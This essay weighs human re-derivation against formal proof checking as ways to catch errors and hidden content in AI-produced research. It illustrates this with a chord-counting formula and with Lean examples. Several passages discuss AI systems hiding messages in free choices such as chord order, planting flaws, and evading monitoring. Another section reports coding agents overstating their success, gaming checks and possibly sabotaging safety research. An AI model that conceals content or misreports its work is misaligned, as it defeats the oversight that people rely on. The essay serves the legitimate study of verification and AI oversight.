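# Human re-derivation of AI-produced research: does it catch errors and hidden content?

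## What it means to re-derive a result, and what the rule is for

Re-deriving a result means producing it again through one's own reasoning or work, rather than reading someone else's derivation. Students re-derive theorems from their textbooks, and laboratories repeat one another's experiments. Some people now propose that nobody should use a research result produced by artificial intelligence (AI) until a person has understood it and independently re-derived it. They expect this rule to catch errors. They also expect it to act as an information filter, because the person would pass on only what they had rebuilt and leave behind anything hidden in the AI's own text, code or data.

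Mathematicians already hold a milder version of this rule. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), a set of recommendations to AI companies based on more than 600 replies from the mathematical community, describes the norm that authors understand their paper's argument, have verified it themselves and answer for its content. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed, leaves responsibility for correctness with human authors alone. An author can meet both standards by careful reading. A few authors hold themselves to a stricter standard. *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps* (2026) presents a proof found with OpenAI's Codex as preliminary because no person has yet re-derived every long local argument line by line. The paper adds that audits by AI systems do not replace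 that work.

The volume of AI-produced research makes the question pressing. In October 2026, OpenAI released 719 AI-generated mathematics manuscripts in one repository, with computer-checkable versions of about 42% of the main results. Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026) point out in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* that human referees could not read such a release in any reasonable time.

### One formula and five checks

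An invented case shows what different checks can do. A mathematician marks n points on the rim of a disc, draws a straight chord between every two of them, and asks an AI how many regions the chords make. The AI returns a formula,

1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4),

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n, with a two-page argument. The argument runs as follows. Draw the chords one at a time. Each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every earlier chord that it crosses. The total is therefore 1 for the undivided disc, plus the number of chords, plus the number of crossings. Every two points give a chord, hence C(n,2). Every four points give exactly one crossing, hence C(n,4). For one to six points the formula yields 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 31. The second page works through the case of six points and lists the fifteen chords in the order of drawing.

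The AI's argument leaves out a condition. The formula holds only if no three chords meet at one point inside the disc. When three do meet, the last one drawn adds one region fewer than the formula allows. For example, with six points evenly spaced around the rim, the three long diagonals cross at the centre and the chords divide the disc into 30 regions.

Suppose also that the AI used the order of the fifteen chords to carry a message. The argument works equally well with any order, so the order is a free choice, meaning a point where several versions would do and the choice between them can carry information. Fifteen chords have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, enough to encode 40 bits, or five letters of ordinary computer text.

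The mathematician could trust the AI and put its two pages into her project. Her only evidence that the formula is correct would then be the AI's record on other problems, and that record can become unreliable. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, notes that a system might perform differently after an update or on a new subject, and asks how anyone would know if people had stopped checking.

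She could instead read both pages line by line, which is roughly what a referee does when a journal's editor asks an expert to judge whether a manuscript is correct, new and worth publishing. Reading will expose a wrong sum or a step that plainly does not follow. The missing condition is harder to spot, because the sentence about four points and one crossing is true. The error is in the unstated assumption that different crossings fall in different places. Idrissi is especially worried about passages like this, where an extra hypothesis slips in among much sensible mathematics. According to Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, polished writing can make such errors harder to find, because a human author's apologetic remark or unusually careful lemma shows where the difficulty lies, and a smooth AI text may lack these signs.

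In a guided re-derivation, the person rebuilds the result after reading the original argument or getting hints from it. Our mathematician puts the two pages away and starts drawing. She may well pick evenly spaced points, since they look tidy, and count 30. She may also remember the AI's argument so well that she reproduces its gap. In *From Formulation to Articulation*, a paper on AI-assisted work in information theory, Tian and Narayanan (2026) observe that reconstruction can expose missing quantifiers (words such as "for all"), hidden assumptions, and mismatches between a program and the theorem it is supposed to support.

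Rowan (2026), in *An AI-discovered smooth random fast dynamo on T³*, describes a case in which ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra supplied the central idea for a proof about flows that amplify magnetic fields. The model's first manuscript had minor errors and a needlessly confusing induction that ran backward in time. Rowan still found the exposition inadequate after several rounds of revision, and chose to rewrite the argument from scratch instead of verifying it. Re-deriving the outline from understanding alone, at a chalkboard with a colleague, convinced Rowan that a quite simple argument would do.

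In a blind re-derivation, the person sees the claim but not the argument for it, so the mathematician gets only the formula. If she can prove it only when no three chords cross at the same point, comparing her statement with the AI's broader one reveals the missing condition. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, insist on that comparison before anyone counts an independent derivation as support. If she finds no proof, she learns little, since the claim may be false or she may have missed the idea. She may also make the same mistake as the AI, because the natural method is to count one crossing for every four points, and the condition is easy to forget.

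A claim can usually be supported by many arguments, so a blind re-derivation need not resemble the original. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) reports an experiment in which three AI models re-proved 465 propositions, and measures how much the results cited in each AI proof overlap with those cited in the human proof. *Long runs of integers with small prime factors and the divisor function* (Freiberg, 2026) describes a smaller trial. Claude Fable 5.1 had produced a new lower bound in number theory from two source texts. Freiberg then gave a fresh session only one of the texts and got a bound of the same order, with a weaker constant, by a different argument. Freiberg has not verified the second argument in detail and draws no support from it.

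The fifth check is a computer check of a formal proof. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) gives the definition of a proof used in logic, which is a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is software in which people or AI systems write proofs in this form so that a computer can check every step. If the AI translates its claim into Lean faithfully, no proof of it will pass, because the claim is false for six evenly spaced points. But the AI may add the missing condition only to the formal version and leave the prose unchanged. Lean then accepts a correct proof of a different statement from the claim on page one. A formal statement that differs in meaning from the intended theorem is called a misformalisation. Eigner and colleagues place the problem between the claim and the artefact, their word for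 whatever the tool runs. The tool's verdict on the artefact can be entirely reliable even when the artefact does not match the claim.

A pass does not provide understanding either. Tao treats understanding as later work, which he calls digestion and describes as turning a first proof into one that people can read, understand and use.

Tian and Narayanan propose a scale for reporting such checks that runs from no complete check, to a check by the authors, to a check by an independent expert, to formal verification. Authors reach the second level if they "checked or reconstructed" the reasoning, so reading and re-deriving count the same, although the case for the rule depends on their being different.

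Comparing checks requires a miss rate, the share of real errors that a check fails to find. If an experimenter plants ten errors in a manuscript and a reader finds six, the reader's miss rate is 40%. The rate depends on the kind of error as well as the kind of check, since someone who catches every wrong sum may overlook every missing condition. Outside an experiment, nobody knows how many errors there were to find, and even defining an error takes some care. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish a confirmed error from a necessary step that lacks justification, an omitted step that a reader can recover, and a case where the checking was too shallow to decide.

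A second check helps less when it tends to miss the same errors as the first. If two checks each miss 40% of errors independently, 16% of errors get past both (0.4 × 0.4). If they miss the same errors, 40% do. Errors that two derivations or two checkers share more often than chance would predict are called correlated errors. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect correlation in research generally: AI agents share weights, training processes and data, and human researchers share biases.

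### Catching errors and filtering out hidden content

Hidden content is anything in an output that serves a purpose the reader does not see, such as a concealed message, a backdoor (a secret way into a program) or a planted flaw. In the example, the hidden content is the message in the order of the chords. The table compares how the five checks handle the missing condition and that message.

| Check | Does it expose the missing condition? | Does the message stay behind? |
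|---|---|---|
| Trusting the AI | No | No, the AI's pages go into use whole |
| Reading the argument | Only if the reader questions the count of crossings | No, the same pages go into use |
| Guided re-derivation | Often possible, but memory may carry the hole along | Yes, unless the person copies the order too |
| Blind re-derivation | Yes, unless the person makes the same slip | Yes, the person never saw the order |
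| Computer check | Yes, if the formal statement matches the prose | No, the formal file can keep the order |

So a check can do one job and fail at the other. If the AI repairs both the prose and the formal statement, Lean certifies a true theorem, but the 40 bits are still in the file. If the mathematician re-derives the formula blind and forgets the condition, nothing from the AI's two pages reaches her notes, but her formula is still wrong for evenly spaced points.

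Freiberg shows what filtering might look like in ordinary practice, although the aim was to make sure the proof was correct. Freiberg checked the first AI proof line by line, rewrote it in new notation, filled in compressed steps and removed the false starts. Freiberg takes responsibility for the printed argument "rather than the model output".

Even a blind re-derivation lets some of the AI's choices through, because the person has to know what to derive. The AI chose both the formula and how to write it. It could have written (n⁴ − 6n³ + 23n² − 18n + 24)/24, which has the same value for every n, and a choice between two forms can carry one bit. A canonical form, the single version of an object that a public rule fixes, would remove that choice. Catching errors and removing hidden content overlap when a flaw is planted. If the AI had left out the condition on purpose, the omission would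 be both an error and hidden content.

### Proofs, empirical findings, and code or designs

Re-deriving a proof means building an argument for the same statement, which may take only pen and paper. If part of the proof is a computation, the person has to repeat the computation and also redo the reasoning that reduces the theorem to it. Tian and Narayanan regard a theorem as provisional if nobody has checked that reduction, even if the numerical certificate is rigorous.

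Nobody can derive an empirical finding by reasoning alone. If an AI reports that a drug lowers blood pressure in some set of patients, re-deriving the result can mean either a computational reproduction, which recomputes the reported results from the original data, or a replication, which repeats the study with new data to see whether the finding recurs. Recomputing can expose a script that departs from the written account. The likely departures that Eigner and colleagues list are a different statistical test, sample or exclusion rule. Recomputing cannot expose a fault in the data, and it still uses whatever the AI hid there. A replication does not use the old data, but it requires doing the study again.

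With code, the person writes a new program from the specification, the description of what the program must do. Passing tests is a weaker standard. Eigner and colleagues note that when the test suites of a standard programming benchmark became more thorough, a substantial share of the solutions that had counted as correct failed. Code is full of free choices, since two programs can behave alike and differ in every line, and writing the program afresh discards most of the choices the AI made. A design, say for a molecule or a circuit, raises a further difficulty. Someone who starts again from the requirements may end up with a different design that works just as well. If they work out why the AI's design functions instead, they understand it but still use that design, with all of the AI's free choices in it.

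### Three positions

Supporters of the rule want a person to understand and re-derive a result before anyone relies on it. Those who favor machine checking would have software such as Lean check the steps and have people check what the software doesn't, mainly whether the formal statement matches the claim.

Others hold that people are too slow or not capable enough to keep up. Tao expects proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can verify them if AI becomes capable enough. *Can we safely automate alignment research* raises the concern that work on making AI systems safe may stay "bottlenecked on slow, scarce humans" while AI speeds up everything else. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, warns that AI-generated solutions in that field may involve arguments humans cannot evaluate. *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* compares anyone who delegates intellectual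 work they could not do themselves to a client who orders something impossible, such as seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink.

Much of the disagreement is about facts. Does redoing a piece of work find errors that reading it misses, and how many more? Are the errors in a second derivation independent of those in the first? How much is left for people to settle after a result passes a machine check? How much hidden content survives when a person rebuilds a result? Are there enough qualified people to rebuild results at the rate AI systems now produce them?

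## The case for requiring human understanding

Etingof's guide for students, *Use of AI in mathematical research* (2026), contains almost the whole rule. It tells young mathematicians to check and understand any AI output they use "in full detail, leaving no stone unturned", to rewrite it in their own way, and to be ready to explain all of it on the spot. If the output is a proof, they should end by writing their own. Etingof warns that AI models produce good-looking arguments that rest on absurd and often unstated assumptions, such as that all odd numbers are prime. Etingof's more important reason is that students who leave the work to an AI neither learn mathematics nor enjoy it.

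The case for requiring human understanding to catch both errors and hidden content has to be assembled from separate sources. On hidden content, UK AISI asks researchers for theoretical limits on how much information an AI system can conceal in its outputs, because concealed messages would defeat monitoring. It treats this as a problem in information theory and does not attach a rule about human understanding. Etingof comes closest to addressing hidden content in a warning that an AI may copy someone's work without saying so. Rewording the output gives little protection because the borrowed idea remains, so Etingof tells students to trace the sources even of output they only paraphrase.

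### Proofs that nobody can survey

The demand for understanding is older than language models. In the 1970s Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. They used a computer to work through many cases. The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979). He held that a proof must convince a rational person, rest on logical relations alone, and be surveyable, meaning that mathematicians can go through it and verify it. Appel and Haken's proof failed the last condition. Tymoczko argued that it had a gap, which they had filled with the results of a well-planned experiment.

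Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. Nobody rejects a proof because students cannot follow it, so it is unclear why a proof should be faulted for being difficult for professionals. Computer scientists have since checked the four colour theorem with a proof assistant, which largely resolves the concern about bugs in the original program.

William Thurston explained the controversy differently in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He thought that few people doubted the theorem, but that they wanted to understand the proof as well as know that the theorem was true. A computer check would not give them that understanding. For Thurston, the basic question about the profession was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics.

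In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, written after the AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, De Toffoli and Duede say that proofs have traditionally been something experts can understand, discuss and pass on. Such a proof gives its reader a reason to believe the theorem without relying on testimony, because the reader can in principle check it alone. De Toffoli and Duede admit that human proofs are full of gaps, tacit assumptions and small mistakes, and that in practice mathematicians take one another's word outside their own areas.

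Tanswell and Berg (2025), in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*, go further and argue that a language model's proof lacks properly mathematical justification even if a computer verifies it or a person checks it. Supporters of the rule cannot accept this, because they think a proof is as good as any other once a person has rebuilt it.

### Rebuilding exposes steps that readers skip

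An expert can miss an error by reading the way Thurston describes reading in a familiar field. He looks for the thoughts between the lines and skims paragraphs of equations once he recognises the idea they express. Often he could write the argument out more easily than work out what the authors wrote. He compares this to plugging in a new toaster without reading the 16-page manual. The habit is efficient when author and reader think alike, but in an AI's text a reader may recognise a familiar idea and pass over a paragraph that does something slightly different. Having to write that paragraph would force the reader to decide what each symbol covers.

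Thurston's own readers had a similar experience, admiring his notes on three-dimensional spaces before they knew how much detail they would have to work out themselves. He sent the notes to about 1,200 people. The typical reply called them inspiring and beautiful, then added that a seminar had spent three weeks on the details of one section.

Some leading mathematicians now treat AI output this way. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, Martin Hairer looks for flaws in an AI's argument, traces its sources, rewrites it in his own words and discloses the AI's part if it mattered. Etingof adds that writing a proof oneself is usually quicker and more reliable than debugging an AI's text.

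Understanding can also let someone check a result without repeating the original steps. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that he needs no calculator to reject the claim that 131 times 137 is four million, because two odd numbers cannot have an even product. But such tests are coarse. The correct product is 17,947, and an AI that returned 17,949 would pass because that number is also odd.

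Requiring people to understand a result also needs a way to test whether they do. Buzzard's standard is that the result fits in your brain so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, define understanding a proof as rationally reconstructing its underlying plan. By both standards, understanding a result is close to being able to re-derive it. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, treats understanding as a set of abilities, and according to *Boston Review*, no two philosophers now working on the question understand it in the same way. In practice, the tests are like Etingof's, which requires a person to explain everything on the spot. A person can pass that test after studying the AI's argument closely, so it calls for a guided re-derivation at most. None of these writers asks for a blind re-derivation, which would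 do more to keep the AI's choices out.

The argument about skipped steps bears directly on catching errors, but the evidence for it here is testimony. Nobody in this group planted errors and counted how many each method found. Thurston thinks people are poor at checking formal correctness and good at sensing where a proof is weak, so he would expect them to find a doubtful idea more readily than a wrong sign. His experience may also be unusual. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose article had prompted Thurston's essay, warned in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own needs. They also took him to want less emphasis on rigour, although he had written that he did not want to weaken the standard of proof.

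### Understanding shows where a result stops applying

A good proof shows both that a theorem is true and why. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026), in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, argue that much of a proof's value lies in showing why, by connecting a new claim to results the reader already understands.

The formula for chords in a disc is a small example. A mathematician who knows only the formula, 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4), cannot tell what happens when several chords meet at one point. A mathematician who knows why each crossing adds a region can work it out. Suppose k chords pass through the same point. The formula allows one region for every two of them, k(k−1)/2 in all. In fact the first of these chords to be drawn adds nothing at that point and each later one adds a single region, which makes k−1. The formula is therefore too high by

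k(k−1)/2 − (k−1) = (k−1)(k−2)/2.

Three chords meeting at one point reduce the count by one region, and four reduce it by three. With eight evenly spaced points, the formula gives 99 regions. Four diagonals meet at the centre and three meet at each of eight other points, so the true count is 99 − 3 − 8 = 88.

One can object that a user needs to know a theorem's conditions but not the reasons for them. An engineer can check that no three chords meet without seeing the proof. If the AI has left that condition out, the theorem as stated is false, and finding that out is ordinary error-catching. Understanding the reasons also helps a user know whether the result fails outside the stated conditions, and by how much. That is valuable, but someone can use a correctly stated theorem safely without it.

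The objection is weaker outside mathematics. A report of an experiment seldom lists every condition its result depends on. The finding may hold only for balanced data, or only while rounding errors stay small, and a person who knows how the experiment worked is more likely to suspect this.

### Someone has to answer for the result

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* holds humans responsible for correctness and for the completeness and accuracy of citations. It counts independent verification among the values of mathematics, and says that even an extremely long or difficult argument should in principle be understandable without proprietary knowledge or equipment. It also suggests that professional organisations might require humans to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce.

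Tao proposes a stricter test, under which authors should publish a result only if they can convincingly show that they could give a clear, correct and properly attributed expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. He points to the Erdős problems database, a website that collects open problems, which held dozens of AI-generated submissions in August 2026. For many of them, no expert had volunteered to verify the proof and vouch for it, and several submitters said they were not qualified to do so.

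Making someone responsible for a result establishes who must correct or withdraw it if it is faulty. The prospect of embarrassment may also make authors more careful, but assigning responsibility does not itself reveal errors. Responsibility does not strictly require understanding either, since heads of laboratories answer for work their colleagues did. Tao's test is also limited, because a speaker can give a fluent talk on a proof that contains a mistake.

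Taking responsibility for a result is more useful to other people when the person responsible understands it. As a graduate student, Thurston doubted many results that others in his field took for granted, but when he asked about them, people could explain them or send him to someone who could. Readers of an AI's proof can ask the AI questions, but they then have to check its answers too.

### A field has to extend and repair its results

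Thurston began his career studying foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. He proved several dramatic theorems in quick succession, and within a couple of years mathematicians were advising one another to stay away from the subject because Thurston was "cleaning it out". Graduate students stopped taking it up, though he thought plenty of approachable questions remained. He blamed his papers, which assumed a background that few readers had, and his own belief that people mainly wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject themselves and get credit for theorems of their own.

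When he moved on to three-dimensional spaces, he put most of his effort into explaining how he thought and left many theorems for others to publish. That field grew, and its members found further proofs of his main theorem. The comparison rests on his memory of the two fields, and the chance to earn credit may explain the difference as much as understanding does. Still, it is a documented case of many correct results slowing a field down.

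Tao describes five stages that a proof must go through before a field can build on it: generating the proof, verifying it, writing it up clearly, having the community digest and accept it, and canonicalisation. In the last stage, mathematicians restate the result in its natural generality, give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", and add it to the textbooks. Tao considers this stage the slowest and most valuable. AI can speed up the first two stages far more than the last two, and he calls the resulting backlog "proof indigestion". Etingof's guide compares an AI-generated proof to a revelation from an alien civilisation, a comparison he credits to Paul Seidel. Whoever publishes the proof still has to make it understandable to other mathematicians.

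This supports a different timetable from the rule's, which would require one person to finish understanding a result before anyone relies on it. Digesting a result takes years and involves many people, and mathematicians use the result in the meantime.

Weatherall and Wolfson discuss a thought experiment by the philosopher Yehuda Rav, who imagined an oracle that could rule on the truth of any mathematical statement. Rav thought the oracle would doom mathematics, because mathematicians invent their methods and concepts while searching for proofs. The oracle makes no errors, so a person who re-derived its answers would never catch one, and mathematicians who relied on it would lose something other than correctness. Weatherall and Wolfson even argue that an incorrect proof can be worth having if it teaches people something. These arguments are a strong defence of understanding as a goal of research,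 but they give no reason to think that a result nobody understands is likely to be wrong.

There is also some evidence that people can extend a result before anyone has fully understood it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) recounts that within ten days of the Riemann announcement, people working with AI had shortened the proof about 58-fold and extended its method, although nobody had read all of the original. However, much of that work went into making the proof readable. CMS Notes' *After Leiden* describes tools with the same aim, including Patrick Massot's blueprints, which turn a formal proof into a readable document with a map of how its parts depend on one another. Even if a field needs understanding in the long run, it may get much of it with the help of machines.

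### AI-written code in safety research

In AI safety research, the demand for understanding applies mainly to code, because most of the field's evidence comes from experiments. If an AI writes an experiment's code and the code departs from the plan, the results come from a different experiment. The usual response is to run the code, look at the output, and have the AI fix whatever seems wrong. Critics reply that this process removes only the errors that show up in test results, scores and automated reviews. A system that works to improve those signals may even produce more errors that leave them looking good.

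Suppose researchers train a strong model on labels from a weaker one. They often measure success by how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on perfect labels the new model recovers. If the weak model answers 60% of questions correctly and perfect labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a strong model that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap. Now suppose the scoring code counts blank answers as correct. A training method that leads the model to answer 70% of questions correctly and leave 8% blank scores 78%, and seems to recover nine tenths of the gap. Another method leads the model to answer 74% correctly and leave none blank. It recovers seven tenths of the gap, but the researchers drop it because its score is lower. The automatic tests still pass because they check only that data moves through the program. The researchers have little reason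 to look closer, since people investigate disappointing results more readily than pleasing ones.

In most fields a later failure would reveal a mistake in the research, but a mistake in safety research might help persuade a company to deploy a dangerous system before any failure reveals it, a point that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* also makes.

Several measurements support the claim that iteration is not enough. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found agents overstating their success in 34.7% of one set of transcripts and 5.7% of another. The evaluation group METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the runs illegitimate. SpecBench, a test of coding agents, measures the gap between their success on the checks used during the work and their success on checks held back. At the 90th percentile, this gap grew by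 about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length. Giving agents more steps generally did not reduce the cheating.

Newer models generally cheat less on any fixed benchmark, although people then give them harder tasks. The figures show what automated checks miss, but not whether a person who understood the code would find it. METR's result is the most encouraging on that point, because review uncovered the illegitimate runs.

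The critics limit their claim in two ways. They would relax the demand if someone showed that an automated check could reliably detect departures from the plan. They also accept that understanding the code cannot guarantee safety, because a model's behaviour comes from its training and nobody can predict it from the source code. Their argument applies to both purposes of the rule, since the gaps that now produce accidental errors could also let a scheming AI sabotage the work. But they propose expert review of the AI's code, after which the same code goes into use with all of the AI's choices in it.

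### Results that no single person understands

The most common reply to all these arguments is that science already depends on results that no single person understands. McBurnett notes that physics and biology moved generations ago to projects such as ATLAS, a particle-physics collaboration with thousands of authors, and the Human Genome Project. A reader's comment at Asimov Press points out that few people who use GPS understand the relativity it relies on. Mathematicians also rely on others' results in this way, though on a smaller scale. Thurston acknowledges that people sometimes want a validated result only to quote it. He also acknowledges that his colleagues began using his theorem on three-dimensional spaces very quickly, partly because they trusted him and the experts he had talked to.

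The reply refutes the strictest form of the rule, in which everyone who uses a result must have re-derived it. It is weaker against a collective version, in which someone must understand each part. In a collaboration of thousands, one person understands the detector, another understands the statistics, and each can answer questions about their part. People who know no physics can use GPS because some engineers do know it. With an AI's result, there may be no one who understands any of the parts. Asimov Press' *The Legibility Problem* acknowledges that scientists already live with opaque computational methods, but says that until now people still chose which questions to study. It also says that a discovery has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators before anyone can use it, and so has to remain legible to them.

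A group could therefore divide the re-derivation of a long AI result among its members, as it divides other work. This would make the rule easier to follow but also weaken it. In the chord problem, one colleague could re-derive the number of crossing pairs and correctly get C(n,4). Another could re-derive the number of regions and correctly find that each new chord adds one region, plus one more for every point where it crosses earlier chords. Both would be right about their own part, but the formula would still be wrong for six evenly spaced points because neither had checked whether two pairs could cross at the same point.

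## The case for machine checking, and what it leaves to people

A proof assistant would have stopped the two colleagues who divided the chord problem. To join their results in Lean, they would have had to prove that there are as many crossing points as crossing pairs of chords, which is false for six evenly spaced points. Supporters of machine checking want a computer to check every step of an argument, so that people can use the conclusion without understanding or rebuilding it.

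### How a proof assistant checks a proof

Whoever writes a proof in Lean, whether a person or an AI, supplies definitions, a statement and a proof. This small example proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_even (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨j, hj⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := hb
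  exact ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number n as even if n = 2k for some k. The next two lines state that if a and b are even, so is a + b. The last three lines are the proof. They take numbers j and k with a = 2j and b = 2k, then use the distributive law, 2(j + k) = 2j + 2k, to show that a + b is twice j + k.

Lean first expands these short instructions into a proof term, a formal object that contains every step. The kernel, a small part of the software, then checks the proof term. Lean treats each statement as a type and each proof as an object of that type, so the kernel works out the type of the proof term piece by piece and compares it with the statement, replacing words such as IsEven with their definitions where necessary. If the two match, the theorem passes. A proof may use axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics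 in Lean needs only three standard ones, and a simple command lists the axioms behind any theorem.

If we change the 2 in the first line to a 3, the proof still passes, because the distributive law also holds for 3. The theorem keeps its name and wording, but it now means that the sum of two multiples of three is a multiple of three. With a 1 instead, every number counts as "even" and the theorem is trivial. The kernel checks all of these proofs correctly, because the name IsEven has no formal meaning beyond its definition.

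Nobody has to trust whoever wrote a proof if the kernel checks it. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that faults in the software around the kernel do no harm, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof that results. It will also reject invalid proofs from a language model that guesses or tries to deceive. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) describes tools that take a certificate from an outside theorem prover, from which Lean builds a proof for the kernel to check. With the same kind of check, the Lean community could certify an AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis a day after its release.

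### Errors that expert readers missed

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four colour theorem that mathematicians accepted for eleven years. Kempe removed a region with at most five neighbours from the map, coloured the rest, and put the region back. If its neighbours already used all four colours, he freed one by swapping two colours along a chain of adjoining regions. A region with five neighbours could require two swaps. Each swap works by itself, but Percy Heawood pointed out in 1890 that the first can change the chain on which the second depends, so two adjoining regions may end up with the same colour.

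Vladimir Voevodsky, who won the Fields Medal in 2002, took up proof assistants partly because of errors in his own published work. In a 2014 essay he recalled lecturing on one of his papers in 1999 and 2000 while Pierre Deligne took notes and checked every step. Voevodsky discovered only then that a key lemma was wrong. Several groups had studied the paper in seminars since 1993 and used it in their research, and none had noticed. He was able to use a weaker lemma instead. In 1998 Carlos Simpson argued that the main result of another paper, which Voevodsky had written with Mikhail Kapranov, could not be true. Voevodsky remained sure the result was correct until 2013. He concluded that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if it comes from a trusted author and resembles arguments they know to be correct. The first case also supports careful human checking, since he found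 the error while Deligne was checking every step.

Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998, which states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the one grocers use to stack oranges. The proof combined hundreds of pages of text with large computer calculations. The *Annals of Mathematics* appointed twelve referees, who reported after four years that they were 99% certain the proof was correct but could not certify all the calculations. The journal published it anyway. Hales then organised a project to write the whole proof in a form that proof assistants could check, which took more than a decade and ended in 2014 (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026, *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*).

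Formal proofs used to be far too laborious for everyday use. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article with proofs strictly in the form that logic prescribes. AI has made formal proofs easier to write and also more necessary. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, calculates that a system that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently, will complete a chain of 1,000 steps correctly about 0.004% of the time. He also imagines a much better system that writes 100 papers a day, 99 of them correct. He would not rely on it, because he would have to read all 100 to find the bad one, and might still miss it. He would gladly use an AI that produced only ten papers a year if each came with a formal proof and he had learned to read the formal statements.

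Kontorovich considers the objection that the published literature may well be less than 99% reliable. He replies that readers can judge a human paper's reliability from its exposition, its handling of special cases and whether its techniques look standard, whereas 100 papers a day from a single AI all look alike. This is a good reason to want a way of sorting them, but it does not establish his stronger claim that any error rate above zero makes a tool unusable in mathematics. That claim would also rule out machine checking if people sometimes misread formal statements.

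### Accepting AI output only with a proof

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose extending machine checking from theorems to much of what a powerful AI does. They reason that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood, and that checking a proof takes little effort. A complete verifier for Metamath, another formal language, takes only 300 lines of Python. People could therefore demand a safety proof for every program or action an AI proposes, whatever the AI's aims and without understanding how it works. Hardware would enforce this requirement. Chips would run only code that carried a proof of meeting its specification, and DNA synthesisers would not operate without a proof of safety.

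Producing such code takes four steps: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code, and proving that the code meets the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and to leave most of the rest to machines. They doubt the deployed programs would be neural networks, because the inner workings of these networks look too messy to verify. A neural network might discover an algorithm that ordinary code would then run.

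*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) examines when such a proof is reliable. A typical safety claim is that no input can make a program break a given rule. If the claim were false, at least one input would break the rule, and the formal theory could confirm that by calculation. If the theory also proved the claim, it would be inconsistent. A safety proof therefore establishes the claim as long as the theory is consistent and the kernel applies it correctly. But the kernel is itself a program, so its correctness is another claim of the same kind.

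This proposal is almost the opposite of requiring people to re-derive results. It would accept programs that nobody understands, and the AI's free choices would remain in them unless the specification excluded them. Its value therefore depends on getting the specification right.

### How often formal statements are wrong

The most careful measurement is in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, by Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026). They spent ten months writing the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, without the proofs, and reviewed each statement in depth. They then audited every file several times with Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The audits found formalisation mistakes in 11 of the 50 statements. They also found 7 other theorems that are false as published because the paper left out a necessary assumption.

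Most of these seven omissions are trivial. One theorem gives an upper bound on a positive quantity, and the bound contains the factor log ℓ. This factor is zero when ℓ is 1, so the theorem needs the condition ℓ ≥ 2, which the paper does not state. The missing condition in the chord formula is a similar slip. Here the referees of a leading journal and a team of experienced formalisers had both missed it.

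Eleven mistakes in 50 statements is 22%, even after experts had reviewed every statement. We can't calculate the experts' miss rate without knowing how many mistakes they had already caught, but 22% is far worse than the one bad paper in 100 that Kontorovich would refuse to accept. The advantage of machine checking is that people have much less to read. Gusev and Bernal Neira point out that a statement and its definitions are usually far shorter than the proof, so several people and AI systems can examine them.

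Other collections also needed many corrections. FormalConjectures, a repository of mostly open problems written in Lean, contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026 and had merged 511 fixes for misformalisations. That is about one fix for every seven statements, although one statement may need several fixes and the number of undiscovered errors is unknown. Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, ran automatic checks on five widely used sets of Lean problems and their variants, about 10,000 problems in all. They got 4,833 warnings and proved 398 of the defects by machine, for instance by computing a counterexample. Many problems occur in several variants, so these counts do not give an error rate either. One problem had contradictory conditions. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so an AI could "solve" the problem without doing the mathematics.

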